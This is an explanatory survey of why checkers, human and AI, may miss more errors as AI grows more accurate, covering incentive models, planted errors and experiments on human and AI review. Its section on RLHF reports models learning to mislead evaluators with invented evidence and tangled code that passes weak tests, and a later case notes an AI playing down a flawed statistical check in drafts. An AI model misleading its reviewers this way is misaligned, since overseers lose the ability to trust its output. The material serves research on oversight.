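Checkers also need an incentive to inspect outputs, and if they are rewarded only for catching errors, the reward must grow as errors become rarer. Suppose inspecting one output costs a worker $1 in time and effort, inspection always reveals any error, and the employer pays a bonus only for a caught error. Inspection is worthwhile for the worker if the bonus multiplied by the error rate is at least $1, so the bonus must be at least $10 at an error rate of 10% and $200 at 0.5%. If the errors are subtle and inspection reveals only half of them, the required bonuses double to $20 and $400.

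In this simple case, the employer's average cost per output doesn't rise, because paying $200 for one output in 200 averages $1 each, as does paying $10 for one in ten. But many employers don't know which errors a worker caught. They see only whether the finished work is right, and they pay for that. A worker who passes on the AI's output unread then earns 99.5% as much as a careful worker. To make inspection worth $1 to the worker, the employer has to pay $200 for every correct output, not just for the one in 200 that the worker corrected.

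Wharton School professors Hamsa Bastani and Gérard Cachon call this the human-AI contracting paradox. According to a summary by Knowledge at Wharton, they argue that even when a person and an AI together would do the best work, a rational firm may delay adopting the AI, accept its occasional failures, or choose a less reliable system that keeps people alert.

Yin, Su and Li (2026), in *Overcoming the Incentive Collapse Paradox*, derive a general version of the result. With slightly different symbols from theirs, the AI makes an error with probability *e*. The worker chooses a level of effort *s*, which costs them c(s) and reveals an error with probability q(s). The finished output is then right with probability

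1 − e × (1 − q(s))

If the employer pays *R* for each correct output, the worker keeps adding effort until the extra pay they can expect equals the extra cost:

R × e × q′(s) = c′(s)

Here q′(s) and c′(s) are the rates at which detection and cost rise with effort. If the error rate halves, *R* must double to keep the worker's effort the same. In any scheme where pay rises in proportion to accuracy, the expected payment must grow at least as fast as 1/e.

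Random spot checks don't solve the problem. If the AI makes errors in 0.5% of outputs and the employer checks 5% of all outputs, only one output in 4,000 will both contain an AI error and be checked, so a worker who doesn't read the outputs will almost always pass.

Yin and colleagues also prove that under any payment rule based only on the accuracy of finished work, including bonuses for overall accuracy or for agreement with other workers, the payment needed to sustain effort grows without limit as the error rate approaches zero. For workers who care only about their average pay, however, this general lower bound rises only with the logarithm of 1/e, where e is the error rate. When the error rate falls from 10% to 0.5%, the general bound rises about 2.3-fold, while the bound for proportional pay rises twentyfold. Another scheme might therefore cost much less than proportional pay, although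 the proof doesn't show that such a scheme exists.

### Can fewer errors mean more undetected ones?

Suppose an employer pays a worker a fixed bonus of $50 for each error caught. The worker inspects every output while the error rate is above 2% and none once it drops below. If the model improves from 2.1% to 1.9%, undetected errors rise from zero to 19 per 1,000 outputs. If it improves further to 0.5%, they fall to 5 per 1,000, which is still more than at 2.1%. Undetected errors increase in this example even though the better model's errors are no subtler and nobody uses it more.

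The jump is so large because the worker either inspects perfectly or not at all. *Delegation and Verification under AI* (Huang, Xiao and Vishnoi, 2026) lets the worker choose how hard to check. The benefit of checking is proportional to the AI's error rate, so effort declines as the AI improves. With the paper's illustrative values, a worker who scores 1 for checking ability and 0.5 for efficiency catches about 58% of the AI's errors when the AI is wrong 35% of the time, and stops checking once the error rate falls to about 6%. The share of errors missed rises from about 42% to 100%, but the share of outputs with an undetected error falls from about 15% to 6%.

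Incentives therefore give a good reason to expect a rising miss rate, but a weaker reason to expect more undetected errors. Whether undetected errors increase depends on how suddenly people give up checking. Huang and colleagues find sudden changes in a different decision, whether to do a task by hand or give it to the AI. A small difference in checking ability can switch a worker from one to the other, and weak checkers may give the AI so much work that their employer ends up worse off.

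*The Allocation of Decision Authority to Human and Artificial Intelligence* (Athey, Bryan and Gans, 2020) models a firm that must weigh an AI's decisions against the need to keep its employees motivated. One of its conclusions, as Fast Company's *Why organizations might want to design and train less-than-perfect AI* explains, is that better AI can hurt a firm if people respond by trying less.

Still, checking less can be sensible. If an error costs the firm $50 and happens once in 200 outputs, a $1 inspection saves 25 cents on average, so the firm should accept the errors. At that error rate, inspection pays only if a mistake costs more than $200, as a wrong drug dose easily does but a clumsy product description does not. The models also leave out some reasons people check their work, such as professional pride and fear of blame. According to Knowledge at Wharton, professional norms may not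 be enough when the AI rarely fails, but the size of the problem depends on how strong these motives are.

### Planted errors, audits and easier inspection

Yin and colleagues suggest that employers plant errors in a small share of the AI's answers, record the correct answers and pay a bonus to workers who correct the errors. If one output in 20 contains a planted error and the bonus is $20, inspecting an output is worth $1 to the worker on average, however accurate the AI normally is. The employer can also use the planted errors to estimate how often workers miss errors.

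Yin and colleagues' method, which also chooses which items people should label, reached the same statistical precision as the alternatives for roughly 80% less money in a test with survey data and roughly 70% less in a test with protein data. But they assumed that workers respond to bonuses exactly as the model predicts, so these savings are weak evidence of how real workers would behave.

Planted errors also need to resemble real ones. Yin and colleagues suggest altering the AI's answers or reusing mistakes that people corrected in the past. Past mistakes are more realistic, but they include only errors that somebody caught. A worker could become good at finding those and still miss the kinds that everyone has missed. Planting errors can keep workers attentive, but it doesn't give them knowledge they lack.

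Heavier penalties can lead to more undetected cheating if the producer of the work responds strategically. Suppose a contractor gains $1 by cutting corners and loses $10 if an auditor catches them. In the standard game-theoretic solution, the auditor checks 10% of the work, so the contractor breaks even on average by cheating. If the penalty rises to $20, the auditor needs to check only 5%. The amount of cheating stays the same because it depends on the *auditor's* costs and rewards, so with fewer checks, the auditor misses more of it. *AI Alignment via Incentives and Correction* (2026) applies this "paradox of penalties" to an AI that solves problems and another that audits it. It notes that in laboratory experiments with people, higher penalties reduce inspection but also deter offenders more than the theory predicts.

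A more promising approach is to concentrate on checking the outputs most likely to be wrong. Suppose 1,000 outputs contain 5 errors, and the AI marks 50 outputs as uncertain, including 4 of the wrong ones. The error rate among those 50 is 8%, so the bonus needed in the simple case falls from $200 to $12.50. *Designing Human-AI Collaboration* (Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky, 2025) similarly recommends automating the cases where the AI is confident and giving people the uncertain ones. However, nobody checks the fifth error, and more errors will be missed this way if models become more confident in their mistakes.

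Bonuses can also be targeted at cases where a person's judgment is likely to add the most. *When Thinking Pays Off* (2025) reports that this improved the joint performance of people and AI, but also increased mental effort and reduced the number of tasks people completed. It sometimes made people rely less on the AI even when the AI was clearly better.

Employers can also make inspection easier, as Cachon recommends in Wharton's *Why Adding a Human Doesn’t Automatically Make AI Better*. If a better display or an AI assistant cut the cost of each inspection from $1 to 10 cents, the bonus needed at a 0.5% error rate would fall from $200 to $20.

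### Tasks that outgrow the checker's knowledge

Even a well-paid and attentive checker can catch only the errors they understand. Suppose someone catches 90% of errors in subjects they know and 30% in subjects they don't. If 10% of the errors they face are in unfamiliar subjects, they catch 84% overall. If better AI encourages them to ask about more unfamiliar subjects, and the share rises to half, they catch 60%. The rate falls because the checker's habits have changed, even though the AI's errors in any given subject have not.

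Agents can make errors harder to catch because a reviewer may need to follow a long series of actions as well as judge the result. Mitchell and colleagues describe "approval fatigue", in which users who must repeatedly authorise an agent's actions stop paying attention to what they approve. Experienced programmers also take shortcuts, such as trusting that an agent will follow its plan or that code is correct because it passed its tests. Mitchell and colleagues think that long use of AI makes this worse by eroding the skills that checkers need, and that beginners may never acquire them.

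People already depend on doctors and lawyers whose work they can't judge, and societies manage this with licences, second opinions and lawsuits. An organisation can likewise send AI work to someone who knows the subject. This deals fairly well with the objection that people can't catch errors in unfamiliar subjects, as long as experts exist and have time. It would fail if AI's work went beyond what any expert could judge, or if companies stopped training new experts. In MIT Sloan's *In tomorrow’s AI economy, what’s the role of humans?*, Christian Catalini of MIT warns that companies that automate entry-level work may lose the people who would later have checked the AI's work.

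### Output that outgrows the time for review

A hypothetical office uses AI to assess 1,000 applications a year. The AI wrongly recommends approval in 4% of cases, and staff miss half of these errors, so the office makes 20 harmful approvals a year. Then applications triple, while a better model halves the error rate to 2%. If staff still miss half of the errors, the office makes 30 harmful approvals a year, 50% more than before.

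This assumes that staff check 3,000 applications as carefully as they checked 1,000. If they have the same number of hours, they can spend only a third as long on each application. If the miss rate rose from 50% to 80% as a result, harmful approvals would reach 48.

Naito describes the limit with a simple inequality:

V × L ≤ C

Reviewers must skip or rush some outputs once *V* × *L* exceeds *C*, where *V* is the number of outputs, *L* is the time a proper review of each one takes, and *C* is the total time reviewers have. If the workload, *V* × *L*, grows by a constant percentage each year and reviewers' time grows only by a constant amount, the workload eventually exceeds the time available. Naito calculates that with 30% annual growth in the workload and no other growth in capacity, doubling the number of reviewers postpones that point by only 2.6 years. Even a permanent 95% cut in the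 workload postpones it by only 11.4 years.

Japan's patent office received 82,188 applications in December 2025, about 2.7 times as many as in the previous month, and the trade press linked the rise to AI drafting. Naito also cites research which found that patent examiners searched less and granted more patents when promotions left them less time for each application, and that those patents were less likely to be valid.

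Naito acknowledges most of the argument's limits. The model is theoretical and has no measured values for real institutions. It applies where anyone may submit work and no mechanical check can show whether it is right. A hospital that uses AI to read its own patients' scans has much more control over its volume of work than a patent office does.

The total number of errors may also be the wrong measure. In the example with a constant miss rate, each application is half as likely as before to end in a harmful approval. If the extra 2,000 applicants would otherwise have gone without a loan or permit they deserved, the office may be doing more good overall. Naito replies that where errors cause severe or irreversible harm, society tolerates only a certain number of them, however many good decisions are also made.

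Much depends on whether reviewing capacity can also grow by a constant percentage. If it grew as fast as the workload, the workload would never overtake it. AI reviewers might make that possible, because developers can run more copies of them and improve them along with the models they check. Naito expects AI to raise reviewers' output only by a limited factor, since an AI checker can also be wrong and somebody would have to check it. But an imperfect checker can still reduce the miss rate, so the result depends on how good AI checkers are and whether they miss the same errors as people do.

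### Is checking easier than producing?

Optimists' general reply is that checking an answer is often much easier than producing it. Finding two whole numbers greater than 1 that multiply to 8,633 takes a while by hand, but anyone can quickly confirm that 89 × 97 works. Better models may also make checking easier by supplying evidence with their answers. For instance, if a model writes a mathematical proof in a formal language, software can verify each step, and people need to check only that the proof is of the right statement.

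This advantage is greatest when the checker has a clear standard for a right answer and can apply it without redoing the work. It largely disappears when the task is to find everything, because an omission leaves nothing in the output to check. Someone who asks an AI to list all the serious risks in a 300-page contract can quickly confirm that each listed risk is real, but can't confirm that the list is complete without reading the contract. The same is true of a summary that leaves out an important exception, or a security review that reports no further flaws.

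It is also weak where success is poorly defined or slow to appear, as with a research plan or a business strategy. Sometimes the answer meets a written standard that is itself wrong. A program may do what its specification requires but not what the customer needs, and the customer may discover this only by using it.

Even where checking is easy, there can be too much to check. If checking a report takes a tenth of the time it used to take to write one, and AI increases the number of reports twentyfold, checking them all takes twice as long as writing the original number did.

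## Experiments with people checking AI output

In experiments where researchers know which AI outputs are wrong, the share of errors people miss depends a lot on who is checking, how much time they have and how common the errors are.

### History: the experiments up to 2024

The best-known experiments used models that developers have long since replaced, so the error rates are a poor guide to today's systems. The experiments are still useful for understanding how checking goes wrong.

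*Larger and more instructable language models become less reliable* (Zhou, Schellaert and colleagues, 2024) compared 32 models released between 2020 and 2023: ten from OpenAI's GPT series, ten from Meta's LLaMA series and twelve versions of BLOOM, an open model from the scientific community. Some were "raw" models, trained only to predict text. Others had received further training to follow instructions, often with human feedback. All of them answered questions on addition, anagrams, geography and science, and did practical tasks such as rearranging a schedule. The researchers used 15 wordings for each type of task to see whether phrasing mattered.

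The researchers sorted the answers into correct, incorrect and "avoidant", which covers refusals and text that doesn't answer the question. Larger models with more training gave more correct answers. But they also gave more incorrect ones, because they avoided far fewer questions. GPT-4 avoided almost no questions.

This matters for detection because nobody mistakes a refusal for a right answer. A hypothetical older model answers 30 of 100 questions correctly, avoids 50 and gets 20 wrong, while a newer one gets 60 right, avoids 5 and gets 35 wrong. If a checker misses 40% of the wrong answers from either model, undetected errors rise from 8 to 14 because the newer model gives more wrong answers, even though it is right twice as often and its errors are no harder to spot.

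Some of the fall in avoidance mattered little, because raw models often "avoided" a question by producing irrelevant text. When the later models avoided a question, they more often said they didn't know the answer. Zhou and colleagues count this as an improvement, but it was too small to offset the overall fall in avoidance.

People might protect themselves from AI errors by checking only the answers to hard questions. Zhou and colleagues therefore asked people how difficult the questions were. The models failed more often on questions that people considered hard, but they also failed on easy ones, and newer models had improved mainly on the hard ones. No LLaMA model reached 60% accuracy at the lowest level of difficulty. Zhou and colleagues found no sign that the mismatch between human and machine difficulty was shrinking. According to AlphaGalileo's *Large artificial intelligence language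 models, increasingly unreliable*, a press release about the study, OpenAI co-founder Ilya Sutskever had predicted in 2022 that it might shrink over time.

In a second experiment, participants, mostly non-experts, marked models' answers as correct, incorrect or avoidant, or said they were unsure. They often accepted wrong answers, even to questions that people recognise as hard. They caught enough errors to make the AI fairly safe to use only on easy additions and on a wider range of anagrams, which are simple to check.

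Wout Schellaert, one of the researchers, concluded in the press release that user supervision "is not the solution". The evidence supports a narrower conclusion. Zhou and colleagues mainly report people's mistakes by question difficulty, not by which model answered, so their results don't show whether people were worse at catching the newer models' errors. Experts might also have done much better on the science questions.

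In a follow-up document, Zhou, Schellaert and colleagues collected dozens of examples from four later models, including OpenAI's o1-preview and Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet. OpenAI's model unscrambled "tnelcccerneiumleoes" into "electroluminescence" but turned "myyum" into "mummy" instead of "yummy", an error most people would spot in seconds. The examples, which the researchers call anecdotal, show that the next generation of models still made strange errors on easy questions, but not how common these errors were or whether people would miss them.

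### Before and after RLHF

In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (2024), Wen, Zhong and colleagues tested whether training on human approval makes errors more convincing. They used two small models, one for answering questions about long texts and one for programming. People then judged outputs from before and after reinforcement learning from human feedback, without knowing which were which.

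The reading task had 35 evaluators, mostly teachers, writers, editors and college students. They had three minutes to read a question, two possible answers and the model's argument for one of them, and could consult the original text. For the programming task, ten students of computer science or electronic engineering had ten minutes to decide whether a program was correct, and could run their own tests. Both groups earned more for correct judgments.

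Wen and colleagues used two different rewards for reading and one for programming:

| Task and source of the reward | Wrong outputs accepted, before → after | All judgments that were mistaken, before → after |
|---|---|---|
| Reading, people's ratings of similar arguments | 41.0% → 65.1% | 42.9% → 58.5% |
| Reading, votes on Chatbot Arena | 46.7% → 70.2% | 40.8% → 48.2% |
| Programming, two simple tests | 29.6% → 47.9% | 31.3% → 45.7% |

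The models became barely more accurate, but evaluators approved 6 to 14 percentage points more of their outputs. With the first reward, the evaluators did worse than chance.

The middle column directly measures the miss rate. It covers only questions that the model got wrong both before and after training, so the rise means that people became more likely to accept a wrong answer to the same question. The rise can't come from developers removing the obvious errors and leaving the subtle ones. Reduced effort doesn't explain it either, because evaluators used their full three minutes on the reading task in both cases, and on the programming task they spent slightly longer on the outputs from after training (558 seconds on average, compared with 540).

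The evaluators' comments help explain what changed. Before RLHF, the reading model sometimes began by defending one answer and finished by defending the other. Afterwards, its arguments were more consistent and its invented evidence more convincing. In one programming example, the program written before RLHF passed 58.3% of the benchmark's tests, but its clear layout made the mistake easy to find. The program written after RLHF passed only 26.8%, but it was so tangled that the evaluator relied on tests instead of reading it, and it passed every test the evaluator wrote.

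Wen and colleagues also ran a control in which the reward depended only on whether the answer was right or the program passed all the tests. The models became more accurate, and evaluators' acceptance of wrong outputs rose much less than under the flawed rewards. People judging the programs also became better at knowing when to be confident. This is good evidence that the flawed rewards caused most of the problem, and that a model can become more accurate without its errors becoming much more convincing.

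The control is less clear for the reading task. The control's reward did nothing to improve the model's explanations, so evaluators often answered "unsure", which Wen and colleagues count as not accepting the output. A model that learned both to answer correctly and to explain its answers well might produce more convincing errors than this one did.

The main experiment may also exaggerate the effect of ordinary training. Wen and colleagues had noticed that evaluators typically wrote two or three simple tests, so they rewarded programs for passing the two simplest tests in the benchmark. This realistically imitates a hurried checker, but a developer with better tests would give the model less to exploit. For the reading task, they list the question and the answer options as the model's training input, but not the text itself. If the model really trained without the text, it had little chance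 of working out the right answer, and arguing well was the easiest way to earn a reward. It must still have had some way to improve, because its accuracy rose in the control.

Wen and colleagues changed how a model was trained without changing how capable it was. A new commercial model usually differs from its predecessor in both training and capability, and developers use better rewards as well as flawed ones. The experiment therefore shows that training can make errors subtler, but not that errors have become subtler from one model to the next.

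### Recruiters with better and worse AI

People may also miss more errors because they trust a better system and stop checking. For *Falling Asleep at the Wheel*, Dell'Acqua hired 181 professional recruiters to review 44 job applications each and choose candidates for interviews. He randomly assigned them to work with a perfect AI, a high-performing AI, a lower-performing AI or no AI, and told them which kind of help they would get.

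Dell'Acqua built the applications from an international survey that included maths test scores, and asked recruiters to judge only the candidates' mathematical ability. He could then compare every decision with the candidate's actual score, whereas normally nobody knows which candidates a recruiter should have picked.

Recruiters with the better AI were less accurate than those with the worse AI. They also spent less time on each application and were more likely to accept the AI's choice automatically. Recruiters with the worse AI improved as they learned when to ignore it. Most of this effect came from more experienced recruiters, because they were more willing to rely on their own judgment, which helped when the AI was poor but could only add mistakes when it was perfect.

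Of these experiments, this one comes closest to testing the claim, because it varies the quality of the AI while people with similar skills do the same task. The AI gave only a recommendation, so a better AI couldn't word its errors more persuasively. The difference must have come from how people worked with the AI, as models of checkers' incentives predict.

The result is hard to apply to chatbots because the AI predicted who was good at maths but didn't write anything, and recruiters knew in advance how good it was. People may reduce their effort more when they are told that an AI is excellent than when they slowly discover it. On the other hand, people who use a chatbot every day have far more than 44 decisions in which to grow complacent.

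Later work supports a weaker version of Dell'Acqua's finding, that people often fail to improve on a strong AI and sometimes make its results worse. Michelle Vaccaro, Abdullah Almaatouq and Thomas Malone pooled 106 experiments in *When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (2024). On average, people working with AI did worse than the better of the two alone. Working together tended to help when the person was better than the AI and to hurt when the AI was better. The pooled results don't show that replacing a weak AI with a strong one usually makes the pair less accurate, which is what Dell'Acqua found with recruiters.

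### Do people miss errors because they are rare?

People are more likely to miss things that seldom appear, which psychologists call the prevalence effect. In *Rare items often missed in visual searches* (2005), Jeremy Wolfe, Todd Horowitz and Naomi Kenner asked people to look for tools in cluttered images that resembled X-rays of luggage. People missed 7% of the tools when half of the images contained one, 16% when one in ten did, and 30% when one in a hundred did, although the tools were no harder to see.

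People who rarely find a target tend to stop searching sooner and want more evidence before they report one. Some misses may be accidental key presses by people who have got used to pressing "no". Mathias Fleck and Stephen Mitroff found in 2007 that the increase in misses largely disappeared in a simpler task when people could correct their last response. However, Wolfe and other colleagues still found it in more realistic searches that allowed corrections.

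The effect also occurs among professionals. Karla Evans, Robyn Birdwell and Wolfe (2013) had radiologists read the same set of mammograms in two settings. The radiologists missed 12% of cancers in a test where half the cases had cancer, and 30% when the researchers slipped the cases into ordinary screening, where cancer is rare.

If the same thing happens with AI output, people would miss a larger share of a more accurate model's errors even if each error were as easy to see as before. But no one seems to have shown this directly for AI-written text. To do so, researchers would have to plant the same errors in two sets of documents, one where errors are common and one where they are rare, and compare how many of the planted errors people find in each. Dell'Acqua's result fits the theory, but his recruiters knew which AI they had, so the label may have affected them more than how often the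 AI made mistakes. Reading also differs from scanning a picture, because a reader who knows the correct date may notice a wrong one without looking for mistakes.

Until someone runs this experiment, the high error rates in laboratory studies are a reason for caution. Wen and colleagues deliberately used equal numbers of right and wrong outputs for 200 of their 250 questions. People using a model that is wrong 2% of the time may be much less alert than those evaluators, so they could miss a larger share of equally convincing errors.

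### 2026: can readers tell from how an answer looks?

A reader who doesn't know the subject may look for signs of error in the writing, such as vague wording or a hesitant tone. In *Confidently Wrong, Silently So*, Pandey, Pandey and Raghu (2026) tested whether such signs exist in the output of Apple's small on-device language model, which app developers can use. They collected 3,019 short answers for which the model had stated at least 80% confidence. Of these, 858 were right and 2,161 were wrong.

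Researchers measured 15 features that a reader could see in a single answer, including its length, readability, hedging, specific details and stated confidence. They then trained software to tell right answers from wrong ones using only these features. Given one right answer and one wrong answer, the software would rank the right one higher about 55% of the time, compared with 50% for random guessing.

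Pandey and colleagues call the two kinds of answer statistically equivalent, which is weaker than saying they are identical. They had decided that any score below 60% would be useless in practice, and they could be fairly confident that the software's true score was below that. The software did slightly better than chance, but the difference is too small to help a reader decide whether to trust a particular answer.

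Software judged the answers in this study, not people. A person might remember that the capital of Australia is Canberra, or look it up, which the software couldn't do. The result shows that style is a poor guide to accuracy in short answers from this model, but the study didn't measure how many of the errors people would miss. The model was wrong so often that most users would probably learn not to trust it with factual questions.

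Pandey and colleagues tested three other small models and claim that Apple's errors were the least detectable of the four. Their own figures contradict this, although only just:

| Model | Factual answers that were confidently wrong | How often the software ranked a right answer above a wrong one |
|---|---|---|
| Apple's on-device model | 67.9% | 54.8% |
| Gemma 3 4B | 66.0% | 54.2% |
| Ministral 3B | 54.3% | 64.1% |
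| Llama 3.2 3B | 35.7% | 59.1% |

The better models, near the bottom of this table, had the highest scores in the last column. Their scores should have been the lowest if better models made less noticeable errors. Four small models from different companies can't establish a trend, but this comparison doesn't support the idea that models with lower error rates make errors that are harder to notice.

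The errors were also much easier to find by comparing several answers. When Pandey and colleagues asked Apple's model each question five times and discarded its answer if the five disagreed too much, the share of factual questions it answered confidently but wrongly fell from 57.3% to 4.9%. However, this left only 28.2% of the questions answered.

### 2026: experts and planted errors

In *EduPanel*, Dong, Lin and Lee (2026) planted errors in the output of an AI system that scores teaching videos. Twelve people with teaching experience, recruited from universities in Taiwan, rated 12 videos from 1 to 5 on ten qualities, such as factual accuracy and pacing. They gave their own scores first, then saw the AI's scores and explanations and said how far they agreed with each.

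Dong and colleagues had secretly changed some of the AI's scores by at least two points, so the errors were in the AI's assessments rather than in the videos. They analysed 26 of these changes, after excluding cases where the experts had no clear consensus or where spotting the error required outside knowledge.

The experts caught 44% of the planted errors and objected to 10% of the AI's correct scores. Larger errors were easier to catch. The experts caught 29% of two-point errors, 41% of three-point errors and 55% of four-point errors.

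If AI progress mainly makes errors smaller, these figures suggest that people will miss a larger share of them. But smaller errors usually do less damage. Multiplying an error's size by the chance of missing it gives an average undetected distortion of 1.8 points per four-point error (4 × 45%) and 1.4 points per two-point error (2 × 71%), so the smaller errors in this study left less distortion even though people missed them more often. That wouldn't hold for errors whose harm doesn't depend on how big they look, such as a missing "not" in a contract.

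The altered scores were easier to catch because the experts had already scored each video themselves, so an altered score often clashed with their own. The researchers had also warned them that the AI could be wrong, and errors were common. But errors were still hard to identify, because teaching quality is partly a matter of taste and the experts often disagreed with each other. An expert who didn't object to a strange score may have found it reasonable.

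The experts also had trouble with subjects they didn't know. One video on cell division claimed that DNA copies itself in the first stage of division, when it does so beforehand. The AI pointed this out, but all 12 experts had accepted the explanation when they first watched the video, and one admitted to not knowing enough to judge it.

The experts' 10% false alarm rate would matter more if the AI were better. In the study, about six in ten of their objections were justified, because errors were common. If the same experts checked 1,000 scores of which only 10 were wrong, and performed just as well, they would catch 4 or 5 errors and object to 99 correct scores, so more than 95% of their objections would be mistaken. Experts who learned this would have good reason to object less often, and would then miss more of the real errors. People who check a very accurate system therefore also have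 to be good at recognising correct work.

The experts didn't always act on the errors they noticed. They changed their own ratings in 21% of the cases with a planted error and 17% of the cases where the AI was right. Leaving a rating alone is often the correct response to bad advice, but it means that nobody could have found the planted errors from the experts' final scores alone. An organisation that wants to learn from its reviewers' doubts has to ask about them directly.

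### 2026: human decision points in research

Checkers may do better if they see the work at the right stages. In *(Human) Attention Is (Still) All You Need*, Zhu, Wang and Zhang (2026) compared two ways of doing social science with Claude Sonnet 4.6. In the first, the AI did everything from choosing a question to drafting the paper. In the second, fixed programs handled the data and statistics, and a person had to approve the research question, the method and the decision to publish. They ran each version 100 times, using four large datasets on health and population.

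Three expert reviewers then looked for critical failures, such as invented references, impossible research questions or conclusions that the results didn't support. They found at least one in 72% of the fully automatic runs and 16% of the others. The difference was greatest for a little-known set of population registers from Qing-dynasty China, where 88% of the automatic runs failed.

The person doesn't deserve all the credit for this, because the second version also had more dependable software. Zhu and colleagues separated the two causes in another 80 runs, 20 for each combination. These were the failure rates:

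| | With human approval | Without human approval |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed programs handle data | 20% | 35% |
| AI handles data | 45% | 70% |

Human approval lowered the failure rate by 25 percentage points when the AI handled the data and by 15 points when fixed programs did. These reductions are 36% and 43% of the failures that would otherwise have occurred. People therefore removed about the same share of failures when the system was more reliable, which is very weak evidence against the idea that they become less useful as errors become rarer. The 15-point difference comes from just three runs out of 20, and even the 25-point difference could be due to chance.

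Zhu and colleagues count a run as a success if the person spots a serious flaw and refuses to publish. This makes sense if the aim is to reduce undetected errors, but a person who rejected everything would also score perfectly. The failure rate doesn't measure how much sound research the person turned down. The reviewers weren't told which version had produced each run, but they would have been able to tell from a record that ended with a person's refusal.

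In one case, the AI set out to estimate whether a Chinese health insurance scheme reduced inflammation, by comparing rural people who gained insurance with people in cities. A standard statistical check found that the two groups were already on different trends before the scheme began, which undermines the comparison. The AI played this down in its early drafts, but later rounds of review made the problem explicit, and the person refused to approve the study.

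In that case, a fixed program had produced a clear warning, and the person had to take it seriously, not find a subtle error in a polished paper. This may be a better use of human attention than asking someone to find the errors in a final draft. The experiment can't confirm that, because Zhu and colleagues didn't compare early approval with a careful reading at the end. They also used only one model, so they can't say whether human approval would help more or less with its successor.

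### The experiment that is still missing

None of these studies reported how many errors comparable people missed from an older and a newer language model on the same tasks. Dell'Acqua varied the quality of the AI, but that AI didn't generate text. Wen and colleagues kept the questions the same, but compared two ways of training a model rather than two generations of models. Zhou and colleagues studied several generations, but didn't report people's mistakes for each one. It is plausible that people miss a growing share of AI errors, and there is good evidence for some of the mechanisms behind this, but nobody has shown it directly.

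Researchers would first have to decide which errors to compare. If they used only questions that both models got wrong, as Wen and colleagues did, they would learn whether the newer model's errors were more convincing. They could instead use all the errors each model made, to learn what share a user is likely to miss. That share would rise even if developers had merely removed the obvious errors, while the result of the first comparison would not.

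The experiment also takes more work as models improve. To detect a rise in the miss rate from 40% to 50% with standard statistical methods, researchers would need about 390 wrong outputs from each model, with one person judging each. To find that many, they would have to check about 2,000 outputs against known right answers if the model is wrong 20% of the time, and almost 20,000 if it is wrong 2% of the time.

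Instead of having participants read all 20,000 outputs, researchers could show them the 390 errors mixed with a similar number of correct outputs. But errors would then be far more common than in real use, which might make participants unusually alert. Reproducing real conditions would require each participant to read about 50 outputs for every error and to be as interested or bored as people are at work.

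## Experiments with AI systems checking AI output

AI checkers may improve with each new model release, while people's ability to check doesn't. Optimists therefore expect AI to do much of the checking that people do badly. For the share of errors missed to stay level, AI checkers would have to improve as fast as errors get harder to catch.

### Better models are better checkers

AI checkers performed poorly at first. *Evaluating LLMs at Detecting Errors in LLM Responses* (2024) tested 12 models, including GPT-4 and Claude 3, and found that they often did worse than a random baseline. The stronger models wrongly flagged fewer correct responses, but they caught a smaller share of GPT-4's errors.

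Checkers have since improved a lot, at least in mathematics. For *Hard2Verify* (Pandit, Xu and colleagues, 2025), experts spent more than 500 hours grading 200 solutions to recent olympiad-level problems, step by step. GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4 had written the solutions, and 780 of the 1,860 steps were wrong. AI checkers then graded the same steps. GPT-4.1, released in April 2025, accepted almost every step, and its published scores imply that it caught about 14% of the wrong ones. GPT-5, released four months later, caught at least 78%.

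Four months of progress don't explain the whole gap, because GPT-5 reasons at length before it answers and GPT-4.1 doesn't. A fairer comparison is with o3, a reasoning model from the same month as GPT-4.1. Its balanced accuracy was 79%, compared with 87% for GPT-5 and 56% for GPT-4.1. (Balanced accuracy is the average of the share of right steps a checker accepts and the share of wrong steps it rejects, so random guessing scores 50%.)

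Pandit and colleagues also report that models usually judged a larger share of steps correctly than they wrote correctly, and take this as a sign that checking is easier than solving. This evidence is weaker than it seems, because if 60% of a model's steps are right, a checker that approves every step without reading it also judges 60% correctly.

*Do We Need Frontier Models to Verify Mathematical Proofs?* (Naik, Shabadi and colleagues, 2026) compared two leading models, GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, with four smaller open models. All six judged olympiad-level proofs that people had already graded. The smaller models did worse mainly because they accepted more flawed proofs, at a rate on average 13.3 percentage points higher than the leading models'. The rates at which the two groups rejected correct proofs differed by only 1.1 points on average.

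The results also depended heavily on the wording of the prompt. A strict prompt that required step-by-step grading brought the miss rate close to zero for most models, but it also made them reject many correct proofs, and GPT-5.2's balanced accuracy fell by 27 points. A low miss rate therefore means little unless the false-positive rate is also low.

Naik and colleagues found two common ways in which models missed errors. Sometimes the checker repeated the flawed reasoning and endorsed it. At other times it supplied a missing argument itself and gave the proof credit for it. The researchers used this second tendency to catch errors by prompting the model to repair the proof and to mark it wrong if it needed repairs. With a set of 12 such prompts, GPT-OSS-120B, one of the smaller models, found all but a handful of 140 errors. With the strictest single prompt, it found 108.

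Those prompts also caused too many false alarms, so the researchers built a more balanced version. It queries the model 12 times using eight different prompts and accepts a proof if at least eight of the answers approve it. This raised the smaller models' balanced accuracy by up to 9 points; asking the same question 12 times helped less. On one set of proofs, GPT-OSS-120B accepted 14% of the flawed ones with this method, the same share as Gemini 3.1 Pro on its low reasoning setting, while GPT-5.2 on its high setting accepted only 5%.

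So checking can improve even when the underlying model doesn't. But all the checkers judged the same proofs, so the experiment can't show whether they would do as well on newer models' errors.

### Recognising an author is different from recognising an error

The form of checking most strongly correlated with capability is identifying authorship. In *Frontier models need only one text to unmask its human or AI author*, Desai, Bölöni-Turgut and colleagues (2026) gave 72 models texts and asked whether a person or an AI had written the prose of each, and which had come up with the ideas. GPT-4o got both answers right for 27% of texts, GPT-5.2 for 59%, and the best current models for 91%. Among the 61 models with a score on the Epoch Capabilities Index, accuracy rose almost in a straight line with the score (r = 0.94, where 1 is a perfect line).

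This supports the optimists' point that judging AI output can improve as AI does. But a text's author leaves traces in nearly every sentence, while a false figure may be the only error in a report and look just like a true one. If an AI writes 100 answers and 10 are wrong, a perfect authorship detector will label all 100 as AI-written, which doesn't help find the 10 wrong ones. The style of an answer is also a poor guide to its accuracy, as Pandey and colleagues found with Apple's model.

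The two tasks also draw on different knowledge. Models could name a human author much more often when they were familiar with that person's writing, and Claude Opus 5.5 couldn't identify the author of any of 91 stories by writers it didn't know. A model that can recognise the clichés Gemini uses most may not know how much Boeing spent last year.

### Stronger models' errors are harder to catch

In *Variation in Verification*, Zhou, Xu and colleagues (2025) had 15 models answer questions in mathematics, general knowledge and logical reasoning. Each model then checked answers from all 15, so the researchers could vary the strength of the model answering while keeping the checker the same.

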